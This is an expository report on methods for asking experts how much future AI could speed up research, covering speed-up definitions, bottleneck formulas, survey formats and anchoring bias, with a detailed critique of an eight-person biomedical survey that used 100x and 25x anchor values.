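# Asking experts how much future AI could speed up research: survey methods, anchor values and known biases

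## What it means to ask experts for a speed-up

Researchers, forecasters and AI companies increasingly ask experts how much faster work, especially scientific research, would go with AI far more capable than today's. Most of these questions concern general-purpose AI, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, rather than a system built for one task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Experts usually answer with a speed-up, which is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. With a speed-up of 100x, for example, work that takes a hundred days without AI would take one day.

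People ask experts how much future AI could speed up research because nobody can measure it yet. A trial can compare programmers who use current tools with programmers who do not, but it cannot test a system that nobody has built. Some decisions have to be made before such a system exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the planning problem for policymakers as extreme, since each advance that speeds up AI research could also bring the next advance closer. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold that applies once the company observes or expects AI to have doubled the pace of progress. Forming that expectation requires someone's judgement.

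### Elicitation, polls and forecasts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements about an uncertain quantity from people who know the subject. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many such exercises on climate and energy, writes that these judgements should be carefully reasoned and often take the form of probability distributions. The method predates the interest in AI. For *Evaluation of harvest and information needs for North American sea ducks*, ecologists and wildlife managers estimated how well the birds would survive and breed without hunting. Asking experts how much future AI could speed up research also requires them to judge a hypothetical condition, but a far less familiar one.

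Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap replacement for doing the science, but defends it when a decision must be made before the science can be done. He also distinguishes it from polling, which needs a representative sample to estimate what share of a population holds a view. Someone running an elicitation wants the range of responsible judgement in a field, and so picks people who cover its main schools of thought. Eight well-chosen respondents may therefore be enough for an elicitation but useless for a poll. Much of the work on AI speed-ups doesn't fit neatly into either category. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. That is enough people for a poll, but METR calls them a convenience sample and reports that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Such an exercise is better called a sentiment survey,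 because it records what a particular group thinks and does not support claims about anyone else.

A forecast in the strict sense gives a probability for an event, with a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened, and somebody later checks the result. An estimate of the speed-up from hypothetical AI cannot be checked if that AI never arrives. Even if it does, checking requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) relies on elicitation for many of its risk assessments. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* requires organisers to ask for something observable in principle and to specify the units, region and period. The question "How much faster would research go?" meets none of these conditions as it stands.

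The right experts may also not exist. People can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, and Morgan thinks this danger grows as a question moves from natural science towards individual and social behaviour. A speed-up question involves both. An immunologist knows how long a mouse experiment takes and which parts of it can't be hurried, but her training gives her no special advantage in predicting how soon her colleagues would trust an AI's experimental plan.

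### A task, a project or a field

A task speed-up concerns one step of the work, and a project speed-up concerns the whole from start to finish. The two can differ enormously. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, link them with a simple formula:

**total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time**

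Non-compressible time is the part that no AI can shorten, such as the growth of cells or a three-month follow-up of patients.

Suppose a project consists of two steps of ten months each, and AI speeds up the first step 100x but does nothing for the second. The project then takes 10/100 + 10 = 10.1 months instead of 20, a project speed-up of about 2x. Raising the first step's speed-up from 100x to 1,000x saves less than another three days. No speed-up of the first step can push the project beyond 2x, because the ceiling equals the original total divided by the part that can't be compressed. Cutting the second step to five months, however, would reduce the total to 5.1 months and raise the project speed-up to 3.9x. So if two experts disagree about whether AI will write up results 100 or 1,000 times faster, this hardly affects their estimates for the whole project. Those estimates depend almost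 entirely on how long they expect the slow step to take, which a questionnaire that covers only task speed-ups will miss.

The formula assumes that steps follow one another and that the project stays the same. Real teams work in parallel, wait for each other and go back to earlier steps. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this and expect parallel work and idle time to partly cancel out. They also warn against confusing speed with throughput. One automated chemistry system they review handled 16 samples side by side and ran 688 experiments in eight days, while a person would have needed roughly half a day for each. They count this as a speed-up of about 40x, but much of the gain comes from running samples together around the clock. A scientist who needs each result before planning the next experiment would gain far less.

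The speed-up of a whole field, unlike that of a single project, also depends on inputs other than people's time. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, then applies a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its share. A researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and if labour has a weight of 0.55, the company's research as a whole speeds up by about 1.8x. All three figures can describe the same company in the same quarter. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions,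 and the eightfold figure would shrink if AI simply writes longer code for the same job.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from overall progress back to labour. She estimates that for AI to double the overall pace of progress at a company like Anthropic, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because the rest of the progress comes from more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, so her simple model squares that figure, which gives a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settles on very roughly 10x. An engineer who answers "ten" and a manager who answers "two" may therefore agree, if the engineer means labour and the manager means overall progress.

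### Speed or value

People rarely keep doing the same work once they have a new tool, so the speed-up depends on whether it is measured on the old tasks or the new ones. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speed-up of 8/6, or 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed-up of 12/8, or 1.5x. The value gain, meaning how much more valuable the engineer's output has become, falls between the two if the engineer divides the day sensibly. The gap widens when AI saves more time. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's figures become 1.67x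 for the old tasks, 2.24x for value and 3x for the new tasks.

The time formula above measures the speed-up on the old tasks, since it holds the project fixed. A respondent thinking about value could defend a very different number. On Kwa's Cobb-Douglas assumption, a 100x speed-up on half of the work multiplies value by ten, because doing much more of the fast activity makes up for the slow one. If the slow activity is a strict bottleneck, the gain is at most 2x. Two experts who agree about what the AI can do may therefore still give different answers, because they disagree about how far one kind of research work can substitute for another.

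Respondents seem to treat the two questions differently when asked both. In METR's survey, the median speed-up was 3x, while the median value gain was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording.

### Compared with what, and for whom

A speed-up can be measured against research without AI or against today's practice, which already includes AI. OpenAI used the first baseline when it asked scientists to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the speed-up from current general-purpose AI at about 2x. On that estimate, someone who believes that future AI will do a task 100 times faster than an unaided person should answer 100x against the first baseline and 50x against the second. Anthropic's threshold uses a third baseline, the fastest sustained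 rate of progress before AI contributed much.

Assumptions about access matter at least as much. The biomedical researchers who answered Hebenstreit and colleagues' questionnaire had to assume that advanced AI was available and universally used, so their estimates exclude the effect of slow adoption. An organiser who wants to forecast the actual pace of research in 2035, for example, has to account for adoption, budgets and regulation. Universal use can also limit how much each laboratory gains. If only one laboratory has a powerful AI, it can send its manuscripts to reviewers who are no busier than before, but if a thousand laboratories have one, their manuscripts may create a queue. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) find that scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses as the earlier stages of their work get easier.

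### Forms of answer

Organisers can choose from four main formats. A quantile (second row) is a value below which a stated share of the probability lies.

| Format | Example | What an analyst obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "How many times faster would your project go?" | A median, and the spread between respondents |
| Range with quantiles | "Which speed-up do you think has a 5% chance of being too high? A 95% chance?" | Each respondent's own uncertainty |
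| Probability of a defined event | "How likely is a project speed-up of at least 3x by 2030?" | A probability that someone can later score |
| Likert rating of a given number | "Is 100x for data analysis an overestimate, plausible or an underestimate?" | A count of people on either side of the number |

A single number is quick to give but doesn't show how sure the respondent is. It is also hard to average across respondents. If one expert answers 1x and another 100x, the ordinary average is 50.5x and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 10x. Averaging the times they expect the work to take gives a speed-up of just under 2x. METR acknowledges that the proper summary is not obvious, and sees a case for the geometric mean if people's errors multiply.

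Asking for a range takes more work. Morgan gives the example of a colleague about to drive to the airport, who first says the drive could take at most 45 minutes. When Morgan presses him, he remembers a drive of 60 minutes and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for a best estimate only after getting the extremes and several probabilities. The colleague's first range was too narrow, which is typical. Morgan finds overconfidence nearly throughout 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. But pressing the colleague works because he has driven the route many times. A biologist has never done a project with an AI that does not exist, so pressing is unlikely to bring a forgotten case to mind.

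Asking for the probability of an event suits forecasters and requires the organiser to define the event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study on the chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. An answer of 10% gives only one point on the respondent's probability distribution, so the same person might expect a speed-up of 1.1x or 2.5x.

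A Likert scale, a set of ordered verbal answers, gives the least information. Someone who calls 100x a "significant overestimate" could believe in 50x or in 1.5x. Even specialists interpret such words very differently. Morgan reports that when senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency translated "likely" into numbers, the lowest probability they would accept for the word varied across four orders of magnitude. The scale can show whether experts think a number is too high or too low, which may be worth knowing when most people in a field find the number absurdly high.

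### Anchor values and two senses of calibration

A Likert question of this kind has to show a number before anyone answers. Any such number is an anchor value, whether the organisers include it to inform people or introduce it unintentionally through the wording. Anchoring is the tendency of people who start from a given value to adjust too little away from it. This is why Morgan asks for the best estimate last.

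But good practice also requires showing experts the evidence. EFSA's principles call for giving it to them in advance, with time to read it. In this field the evidence consists largely of reported speed-ups, so a summary of the literature is also a list of anchor values. Morgan has a partial solution. He often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and who speaks up after the expert has given a first answer, if it conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the study and revises the answer, but more often the expert knows the study and distrusts it.

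Hebenstreit and colleagues gave their respondents a table of published speed-ups "to provide context and calibration". Here "calibration" means giving respondents a sense of what counts as a large speed-up. In the study of judgement, the word usually means agreement between stated estimates or probabilities and what turns out to be true. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Only this second sense bears on whether to believe the respondents' estimates. Showing them reference values does not establish this kind of calibration, and may make it worse if the values are wrong.

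Validating expert judgement requires questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) cite a review that tested expert judgement in 33 professional studies. The true speed-up from future AI is unknown, so survey organisers can test only the expert, using seed questions whose answers they know or will soon know. Good results on these questions would make the expert's guess about a hundredfold speed-up more credible to the extent that both kinds of question require the same knowledge.

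## Eight biomedical researchers judge a hundredfold speed-up

Hebenstreit and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna studied how far general-purpose AI could shorten biomedical research as laboratories practise it today. They set aside deeper changes, such as replacing animal experiments with simulations, as too hard to quantify. They collected speed-ups from the literature, chose two values to represent a very advanced future AI, calculated how these would affect a typical project, and asked eight researchers whether the values were plausible. The survey is tiny, but the team published the questionnaire and every individual answer, so readers can trace a number from the literature to the survey results.

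Their scheme divides a project into nine tasks. Eight count as cognitive: knowledge synthesis (finding and combining the literature), hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval and permits, data analysis, interpretation of results, manuscript preparation and the publication process. The ninth, experiment execution, counts as physical. They define "maximum-level" AI as AI that does expert-level work of both kinds with little or no human supervision.

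### How twenty speed-ups became two

The team searched databases and preprint servers for studies from the five years up to March 2025 and kept those that reported a measurable gain in speed or throughput. They excluded studies that reported only an AI's accuracy. This left 20 speed-ups from 16 publications, eight for cognitive work and twelve for physical work. Where a source gave a range, the team used its midpoint, so 150–300x became 225x.

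Five of the cognitive values lie between 1.3x and 3x, three between 130x and 225x, and none in between. The physical values are spread more evenly, with four below 5x and eight between 20x and 100x. Hebenstreit and colleagues interpret the lower values as what current AI achieves as it spreads through research, and represent them by 2x. They treat the upper values as a preview of maximum-level AI, and based on these they chose 100x for cognitive tasks and 25x for physical ones. In the version published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, they consider both choices conservative, because 25x comes from the lower end of the upper physical values and 100x is below the smallest upper cognitive value.

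That last comparison depends on averaging, because one of the three sources gives a range of 75–300x, which counts as above 100x only when replaced by its midpoint, 187.5x. The claim of caution also depends on leaving out the lower values. The median of all eight cognitive speed-ups is 2.6x, and their geometric mean is about 10x. The median of the twelve physical speed-ups is 28x, so 25x is typical for its category, while 100x is exceptional.

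Using exceptional results makes sense when the question concerns a far more capable AI, because something that works today in one favourable setting may later work in many. But it means the 100x figure rests on only three comparisons.

| Work | Machine time | Human time | Speed-up | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article on a scientific topic | 8 minutes | 10–40 hours | 75–300x | 187.5x |
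| Analysis of differences in gene activity | 5 minutes | 10–12 hours | 120–140x | 130x |
| Computational research cycle | 8 hours | 7–14 weeks | 150–300x | 225x |

The machine time for the encyclopedia articles comes from Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. Their system, PaperQA2, wrote 240 articles about human genes in an average of 491.5 seconds each. Expert graders, who did not know the source of each text, found that 13.5% of its statements had a citation that did not support them, against 24.9% in the matching Wikipedia articles. Hebenstreit and colleagues took the human time from a weaker source, a 2008 piece in Wikipedia's community newspaper about the writers of "featured" articles, which Wikipedia considers its best.

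The developer's own estimate is much lower. According to FutureHouse's *WikiCrow*, which describes an earlier version of the same tool, an expert would have needed about 60,000 hours to write 15,616 gene articles, or 3.8 hours per article. If the tool takes eight minutes per article, changing only the human baseline lowers the speed-up from 187.5x to 29x.

The largest of the three values comes from BioResearcher, a system that Luo, Shi and colleagues built to run biomedical studies that need only a computer (*From Intention to Implementation*, 2024). It searches the literature, designs an analysis, and writes and runs the code. Comparing the system's eight hours with 7–14 weeks of human time gives a speed-up of 150–300x only if every week counts as 168 hours. With 40-hour weeks, the speed-up is 35–70x. Counting calendar time is defensible, because that is how a project's length is measured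 and a machine can work through the night. But the human time for the encyclopedia articles is in working hours, so the midpoints that the team placed side by side don't measure time in the same way.

Luo and colleagues gave BioResearcher eight research objectives from a biomedical laboratory, and on average it successfully ran the code for 63% of the tasks it had planned. They classed about two thirds of the errors as minor, such as a wrong file path, and only about 5% as severe. Someone still has to find and correct these errors, and a comparison of machine hours with human weeks leaves out that person's time.

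This omission may explain part of the gap between 3x and 130x. Most of the lower values are for people who did consulting, writing or programming with an AI assistant, so their time includes reading and correcting its output. The upper values are based only on how long a machine runs by itself. If a researcher spends two hours checking an article that took eight minutes to generate, the speed-up over 10–40 hours of writing is about 5–19x. The gap may therefore come as much from how time was measured as from differences between generations of AI.

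### The physical values and the missing tasks

The twelve physical values come from only eight publications. Rapp, Bremer and Romero, who built an automated laboratory for protein engineering, account for three of the values. Their project took six months, compared with 6–12 months for the usual approach, a speed-up of 1–2x. They suggested that better planning could raise this to 3–6x and that continuous operation could, at best, raise it to 15–50x. Only the first speed-up was achieved, but the review counts all three equally.

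Another value, 55x, is the average of two speed-ups with different baselines. The developers of a mobile chemistry robot estimated a gain of about 10x over semi-automated methods and a much larger gain over manual work. Hebenstreit and colleagues reduced the larger figure to 100x to account for the length of the whole experiment. The average of 10x and 100x doesn't measure the speed-up over any method in use. A second value of 55x is the midpoint of a projection of what robots and machine learning might achieve together. Two more, 2x and 90x, come from Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that sells access to automated laboratories. The 100x value comes from an anecdote about a PhD student who repeated years of earlier work in a week. Repeating a project is much easier than doing it the first time, because the dead ends are already known.

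Without the projections, the company's claims and the anecdote, five values remain: 1.5x, 1.7x, 20x, 24x and 40x. Their median is 20x, fairly close to the anchor value of 25x. The problem is that none of the five comes from work with animals or patients. The three higher ones come from picking bacterial colonies, heating ceramic materials and running chemistry experiments in batches. The two lower ones come from making a set of 20 compounds and from the protein-engineering project.

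The review also gives no speed-up figure for ethics approval or peer review, yet the team applied 100x to every cognitive task. They acknowledge most of the general difficulties, warning that impressive figures often come from optimised settings or single sub-tasks, that the choice of baseline matters, and that journals may favour optimistic results. They treat the published values as current upper limits, but they passed little of this caution on to the respondents.

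### From 36 months to 3.6

Before turning to the survey, Hebenstreit and colleagues applied their values to an imaginary 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. It consists of 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which cannot be compressed. If AI doubles the speed of everything except those three months, the project takes 19.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8x. If AI speeds up only the cognitive work, by 100x, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If it also speeds up the compressible laboratory work by 25x, the project takes 3.6 months, a speed-up of 10x.

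*Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), MedUni Vienna's summary for the public, gives the tenfold figure for the effect of a very rapid acceleration. That figure depends much more on the three months of non-compressible time than on the hundredfold cognitive speed-up. Halving the cognitive speed-up to 50x adds only about a week to the project. Doubling the non-compressible time to six months brings the total to 6.5 months and reduces the overall speed-up to 5.6x. The three months are an assumption, and a project that follows patients for a year would take at least twelve months however good the AI was.

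### What the respondents saw

The team contacted researchers who had published biomedical studies in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Immunity*, between 2020 and 2025. They wanted first authors who had led the research or last authors who had coordinated it, because these authors know a project from the first idea to publication. Eight took part. The team gives no response rate in its account of the selection.

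The web questionnaire's introductory page explains what general-purpose AI is and describes its potential to accelerate discovery as "immense". It then quotes published speed-ups: 100x for knowledge synthesis, 150–300x for research cycles, 10–100x for automated experiments and 100x for the PhD student's project. It omits the values between 1.3x and 3x. It also credits Skarlinski and colleagues with reporting the 100x for knowledge synthesis, although Hebenstreit and colleagues derived that figure by combining the machine time with a human time from another source. The two anchor values follow these examples, and the team calls them "plausible upper-bound estimates" for future AI.

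Respondents then had to imagine a scenario that the team describes as "currently very futuristic". In it, AI reliably plans, carries out and interprets research at a human level and "at vastly increased speeds". Everyone uses it, including collaborators, ethics committees, reviewers and editors. Because the scenario assumes that the AI is fast and that people adopt it, a biomedical expert mainly has to judge what would still hold a project back. This is closer to her knowledge than forecasting AI.

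Respondents first gave the total length of their own project in months and divided it among the nine tasks. The parts had to add up to the total, so anyone whose team had analysed data while still running experiments had to assign each overlapping month to one task or the other.

For each task, the form then repeated the anchor value as the result of "our analysis" and asked respondents how plausible it was in the context of their project. The five possible answers ranged from "significant overestimate" to "significant underestimate". A "significant overestimate" meant that the plausible speed-up was "likely much lower", and a "moderate overestimate" meant that it was "likely moderately lower", but the form gave no figures for either. A respondent could also accept 100x as an upper bound for the field and still call it too high for her own project, since few projects reach an upper bound.

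The form stated that the speed-up assumed institutional processes would also adapt, but only for two of the nine tasks, ethics approval and publication.

Respondents then rated twelve factors, such as biological time limits and data quality, on a scale from an insignificant to a crucial limit. The form presented these as reasons why the actual speed-up might fall short of the anchor values, but it didn't list reasons why the speed-up might exceed them. The form ended with space for comments.

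### The ratings task by task

The table combines the respondents' average time for each task with their ratings. The third column shows how long the task would take at the anchor value.

| Task | Average months | Days at 100x (execution: 25x) | Significant overestimate | Moderate overestimate | Plausible | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
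| Hypothesis generation | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 24 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 3.8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Manuscript preparation | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Publication process | 13.6 | 4.1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

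One person skipped experiment design and one skipped ethics approval. All seven who rated experiment design considered 100x an overestimate. Seven of eight said the same of 100x for hypothesis generation, and seven of eight said so of 25x for experiment execution. Hebenstreit and colleagues write that the experts judged these three values to be "strongly overestimated", and they kept the phrase in the published version. However, 15 of the 21 overestimate ratings were "moderate" and six were "significant", so the respondents largely agreed that the values were too high, but most did not say they were much too high.

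The respondents gave 70 ratings across the nine tasks. They rated the anchor value an overestimate in 40, plausible in 23 and an underestimate in seven. Only eight ratings were "significant overestimate", which is remarkably little outright rejection of a hundredfold speed-up from a group that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe as sceptical about much of the work.

According to the paper, experts found large speed-ups most plausible for administrative and writing tasks. The ratings support this for ethics approval, where only one of seven experts thought 100x was too high, and for manuscripts, where two of eight did. The eight split almost evenly on publication. Data analysis received five "plausible" ratings, more than any other task, though no one thought AI could exceed 100x on it.

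Some of these judgements look odd when converted to days. At 100x, submission, peer review and revision together would take about four days instead of more than thirteen months, and five of the eight respondents considered this plausible or even too slow. Yet everyone who answered thought 1.4 days was too short for designing an experiment. The form showed only ratios, and the respondents may not have converted them to days.

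The condition about institutions probably explains part of the contrast. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review. Most of the delay is waiting, so it could shrink enormously without requiring great intelligence if journals and reviewers had already adapted. The form assumed that they had, although getting them to adapt is the hard part. One respondent rejected the assumption, commenting that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' responses "cannot be changed". If publication still took 13.6 months while everything else reached the anchor values, the average project would take 14.8 months, a speed-up of just under 5x.

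For experiment execution, a 25x speed-up would shrink the average of almost 20 months to 24 days, which is impossible for a project whose cells, animals or patients need longer than that. One respondent, for example, had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. Even in the team's own 36-month example, laboratory work speeds up only 3.6x, from twelve months to 3.4, because the 25x applies only to the nine months that could be compressed. The form, however, asked about 25x for the whole task. A respondent who agreed with every assumption in the example should therefore have ticked "overestimate", so the seven ratings are weak evidence of disagreement with the team.

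### Two projects behind the same rating

The average project lasted 72 months, twice as long as the imaginary one. About 52 months went to cognitive tasks and about 20 to experiment execution. At 100x and 25x, with no non-compressible time, the calculation is:

**52.5/100 + 19.9/25 = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 months**

This is a speed-up of about 55x. If AI speeds up execution only 2x and everything else stays the same, the result is:

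**52.5/100 + 19.9/2 = 0.5 + 9.9 = 10.5 months**

The speed-up is now about 7x, so a six-year project would take most of a year, compared with six weeks in the other scenario. The ratings can't be used to distinguish these scenarios. Someone who expects 20x for execution would probably tick "moderate overestimate" and someone who expects 2x might tick "significant", but the form doesn't define the boundary between the two.

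The range widens when all three tasks that respondents considered overestimated vary together. If hypothesis generation and experiment design reach 80x, execution reaches 20x and the remaining tasks reach 100x, the average project takes about a month and a half, a 47x speed-up. If the same three tasks reach only 2x, it takes 14.6 months, a 5x speed-up. Both cases fit the finding that nearly everyone thought the three values were too high.

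The lack of precision matters little for most cognitive tasks. Whether AI speeds up data analysis 50x or 200x, for example, changes the length of the average project by less than six days. But the total depends most on execution, where a "moderate overestimate" could mean a difference of many months. It would have helped to ask respondents what speed-up they would substitute for 25x, and how many months of the project no AI could have shortened. The team's formula uses the second number, and a researcher who has run the project could provide it from experience.

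The months that respondents reported are more informative than their ratings. Execution took between 17% and 34% of the time in the eight projects. If laboratory work took as long as it does now and everything else took no time, the speed-up would be at most 6x with the 17% share and 2.9x with the 34% share. These limits depend on respondents' memories and on where they drew the lines between tasks, but not on anyone's opinion of future AI. One respondent pointed out that revisions appeared under both manuscript preparation and publication. Publication took anywhere from one month to 28, so an average of the eight projects is a poor estimate for any one of them.

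The paper counts 73% of project time as cognitive, but this includes ethics approval and publication, which together make up more than a fifth of the average project. Both depend on other people's schedules at least as much as on anyone's thinking, so faster reasoning alone would not shorten them.

### What would hold research back

Of the twelve limiting factors, Hebenstreit and colleagues give most attention to assimilation by the scientific community. Two respondents considered it a moderate limit, four a major one and two a crucial one. Every other factor had at least one rating below moderate. Three other factors received more "crucial" ratings, with three each: biological and physical time limits, the quality and availability of data, and the need for a human to take responsibility. For each of these three, at least one respondent chose "insignificant".

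The form gives a clearer idea than the paper of what the eight researchers meant by assimilation. It defined the term as the rate at which scientists can absorb, verify and build on a much larger volume of findings. The paper's abstract instead describes the bottleneck as the assimilation of new tools, and MedUni Vienna repeats this as the community's ability to adopt them. Training and better software might help people adopt tools, but they would not give a field more hours to read and check results. The scenario already assumed that everyone used the AI, so adoption should hardly have mattered.

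Respondents were less worried about human strategic direction, meaning the need for people to set goals and priorities. Four called it a minor limit, one called it insignificant, and three called it major. Ratings of biological time limits covered the whole scale. Respondents had different projects in mind, which an average rating would hide. A computational study involves little waiting, but one respondent's project needed blood samples from 200 people, and the respondent noted that drawing blood takes a definite time even with the best AI.

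In the longest comment, a researcher recalled spending twelve months on experiments to optimise the wrong thing, and doubted that a faster but no wiser AI would have prevented this. It might even waste money faster by running around the clock. An AI with better judgement could have saved the whole year by advising against the experiments. The framework would not capture that gain, because it measures how quickly AI could do the same work.

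The same respondent had not checked the references behind the published speed-ups and assumed that they took practical matters into account. The team's choices in the review may therefore have affected the answers without any scrutiny. The respondent also warned, "I would not give a lot of weight to my predictions".

### A record of sentiment

Hebenstreit and colleagues call the survey exploratory, say they were not aiming for statistical generalisability, and describe their goal as capturing the "current sentiment and informed judgment" of experts. They list the small number of respondents and possible selection bias among its limitations. In this report's terms it is a sentiment survey, and it has real merits as one. Each respondent judged a project they had led or coordinated, instead of research in general. Breaking each project into nine tasks revealed differences that a single question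 about "science" would have missed. Respondents also gave reasons for their ratings in comments, and the open data made every recalculation above possible.

An anchor value tends to pull estimates towards itself, so respondents who called 25x too high for laboratory work, even after seeing a page of large speed-ups, probably had lower figures in mind. The "plausible" ratings are less reliable, because people can agree without much conviction to a number that researchers present as their own result. The objection about laboratory work is also consistent with the backlog of untested hypotheses that scientists described to Codreanu and colleagues in 2026.

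Eight people is still a very small sample. If one person had answered differently, the result for a task would have shifted by 12.5 percentage points, which could have turned the four "plausible" ratings for manuscripts into a majority. All eight had published in prominent journals, and their projects lasted six years on average. Researchers who had shorter projects or abandoned theirs might divide the time differently and see other obstacles. The team also did not select anyone for knowledge of AI, though such knowledge matters more for judging whether an AI could design an experiment than for judging how long the experiment would take.

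For the 2026 version, Hebenstreit and colleagues did not recruit more respondents or ask the first eight for numbers. They added details of the literature search, the explanation of why they consider their values conservative, and a list of future work. They call for testing their estimates against data from laboratories that use AI, including the time and cost of setting up the systems, and for controlled experiments with AI in scientific review.

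They also did not vary the anchor values. Every respondent saw the same 100x and 25x after the same introduction, so we can't separate what respondents already believed from the form's influence on them. A second group could have rated 10x for the same tasks, and a third could have given its own estimates before seeing any. If most of the second group had also called the value "moderately" too high, the ratings would be better evidence of how people respond to a number on a form than of the future of biomedical research.

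## How a suggested number changes the answer

Psychologists measure how much a number influences later answers by showing different numbers to different groups. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

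A suggested number can also sway professionals in their own field. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it, and varied the listing price they saw. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, while agents who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The students' valuations shifted only slightly more.

Suggested numbers can sway legal professionals even when they carry little or no information, unlike a listing price, which may reflect what the seller knows about the house. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges with more than 15 years' experience considered a demand of either 12 or 34 months in prison from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer for the same crime.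 In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three psychologists had legal professionals determine the demand by throwing dice loaded to total 3 or 9. The sentences still moved towards the demand. According to interest.co.nz, a financial news site, they averaged five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9.

### The anchoring index

To compare experiments that use percentages, dollars and months, psychologists divide the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

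**anchoring index = difference between the median answers / difference between the anchors**

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. In the table, the wheel's figures are medians and the others are averages.

| Experiment | Anchors | Answers | Index |
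|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, wheel of fortune | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
| House value, estate agents | $65,900 and $83,900 | $67,800 and $75,200 | 0.41 |
| Prison sentence, student's demand | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 0.36 |
| Prison sentence, dice | 3 and 9 months | 5 and 8 months | 0.50 |

Speed-ups need one change to the formula, because they are ratios. The index should be the same whether answers are stated as speed-ups or as the share of the original time that the work would still take, but ordinary subtraction gives different results. In an invented example, one group sees 10x and gives a median answer of 8x, while another sees 100x and gives a median of 25x. The index is then (25 − 8) / (100 − 10), or 0.19, which looks small. Stated as shares of the original time, the medians are 12.5% and 4%, the anchors are 10% and 1%, and the index is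 8.5/9, or 0.94.

Logarithms solve the problem, because they turn equal ratios into equal distances:

**log(25/8) / log(100/10) = 0.49 / 1 = about 0.5**

Respondents' answers moved about half as far as the anchors on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1x to 10x is as big a step as going from 10x to 100x. The result is the same for speed-ups and for remaining time.

The index also gives a rough estimate of what people would have said without an anchor, if we assume that each person's answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the anchor on the logarithmic scale, with the anchor's weight equal to the index. In the invented example, both groups' medians then imply an original estimate of about 6.4x. The assumption may be wrong, but a third group that saw no number could test it. A median of 20x in that group would refute it.

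The index requires numerical answers from groups that saw different anchors, so nobody can compute it for the biomedical questionnaire. The questionnaire resembled only the first half of the wheel experiment, in which people say whether the value is higher or lower than the anchor. It had no equivalent of the second half, in which they give their own estimate.

### How large the effect usually is, and for whom

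The newest large meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remains large after corrections for journals' preference for positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.825 means that a typical person who sees the high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who see the low one.

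The average standardised effect of 0.825 depends on how much people within a group disagree, so it can't be read as an anchoring index. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a forum discussion, examines a replication in which the average answers were closer together than in the original experiment, although the standardised effect was larger. The effects in the meta-analysis also vary widely, and about 94% of that variation reflects more than sampling error, so a survey organiser can't assume an effect of 0.825 in their own survey.

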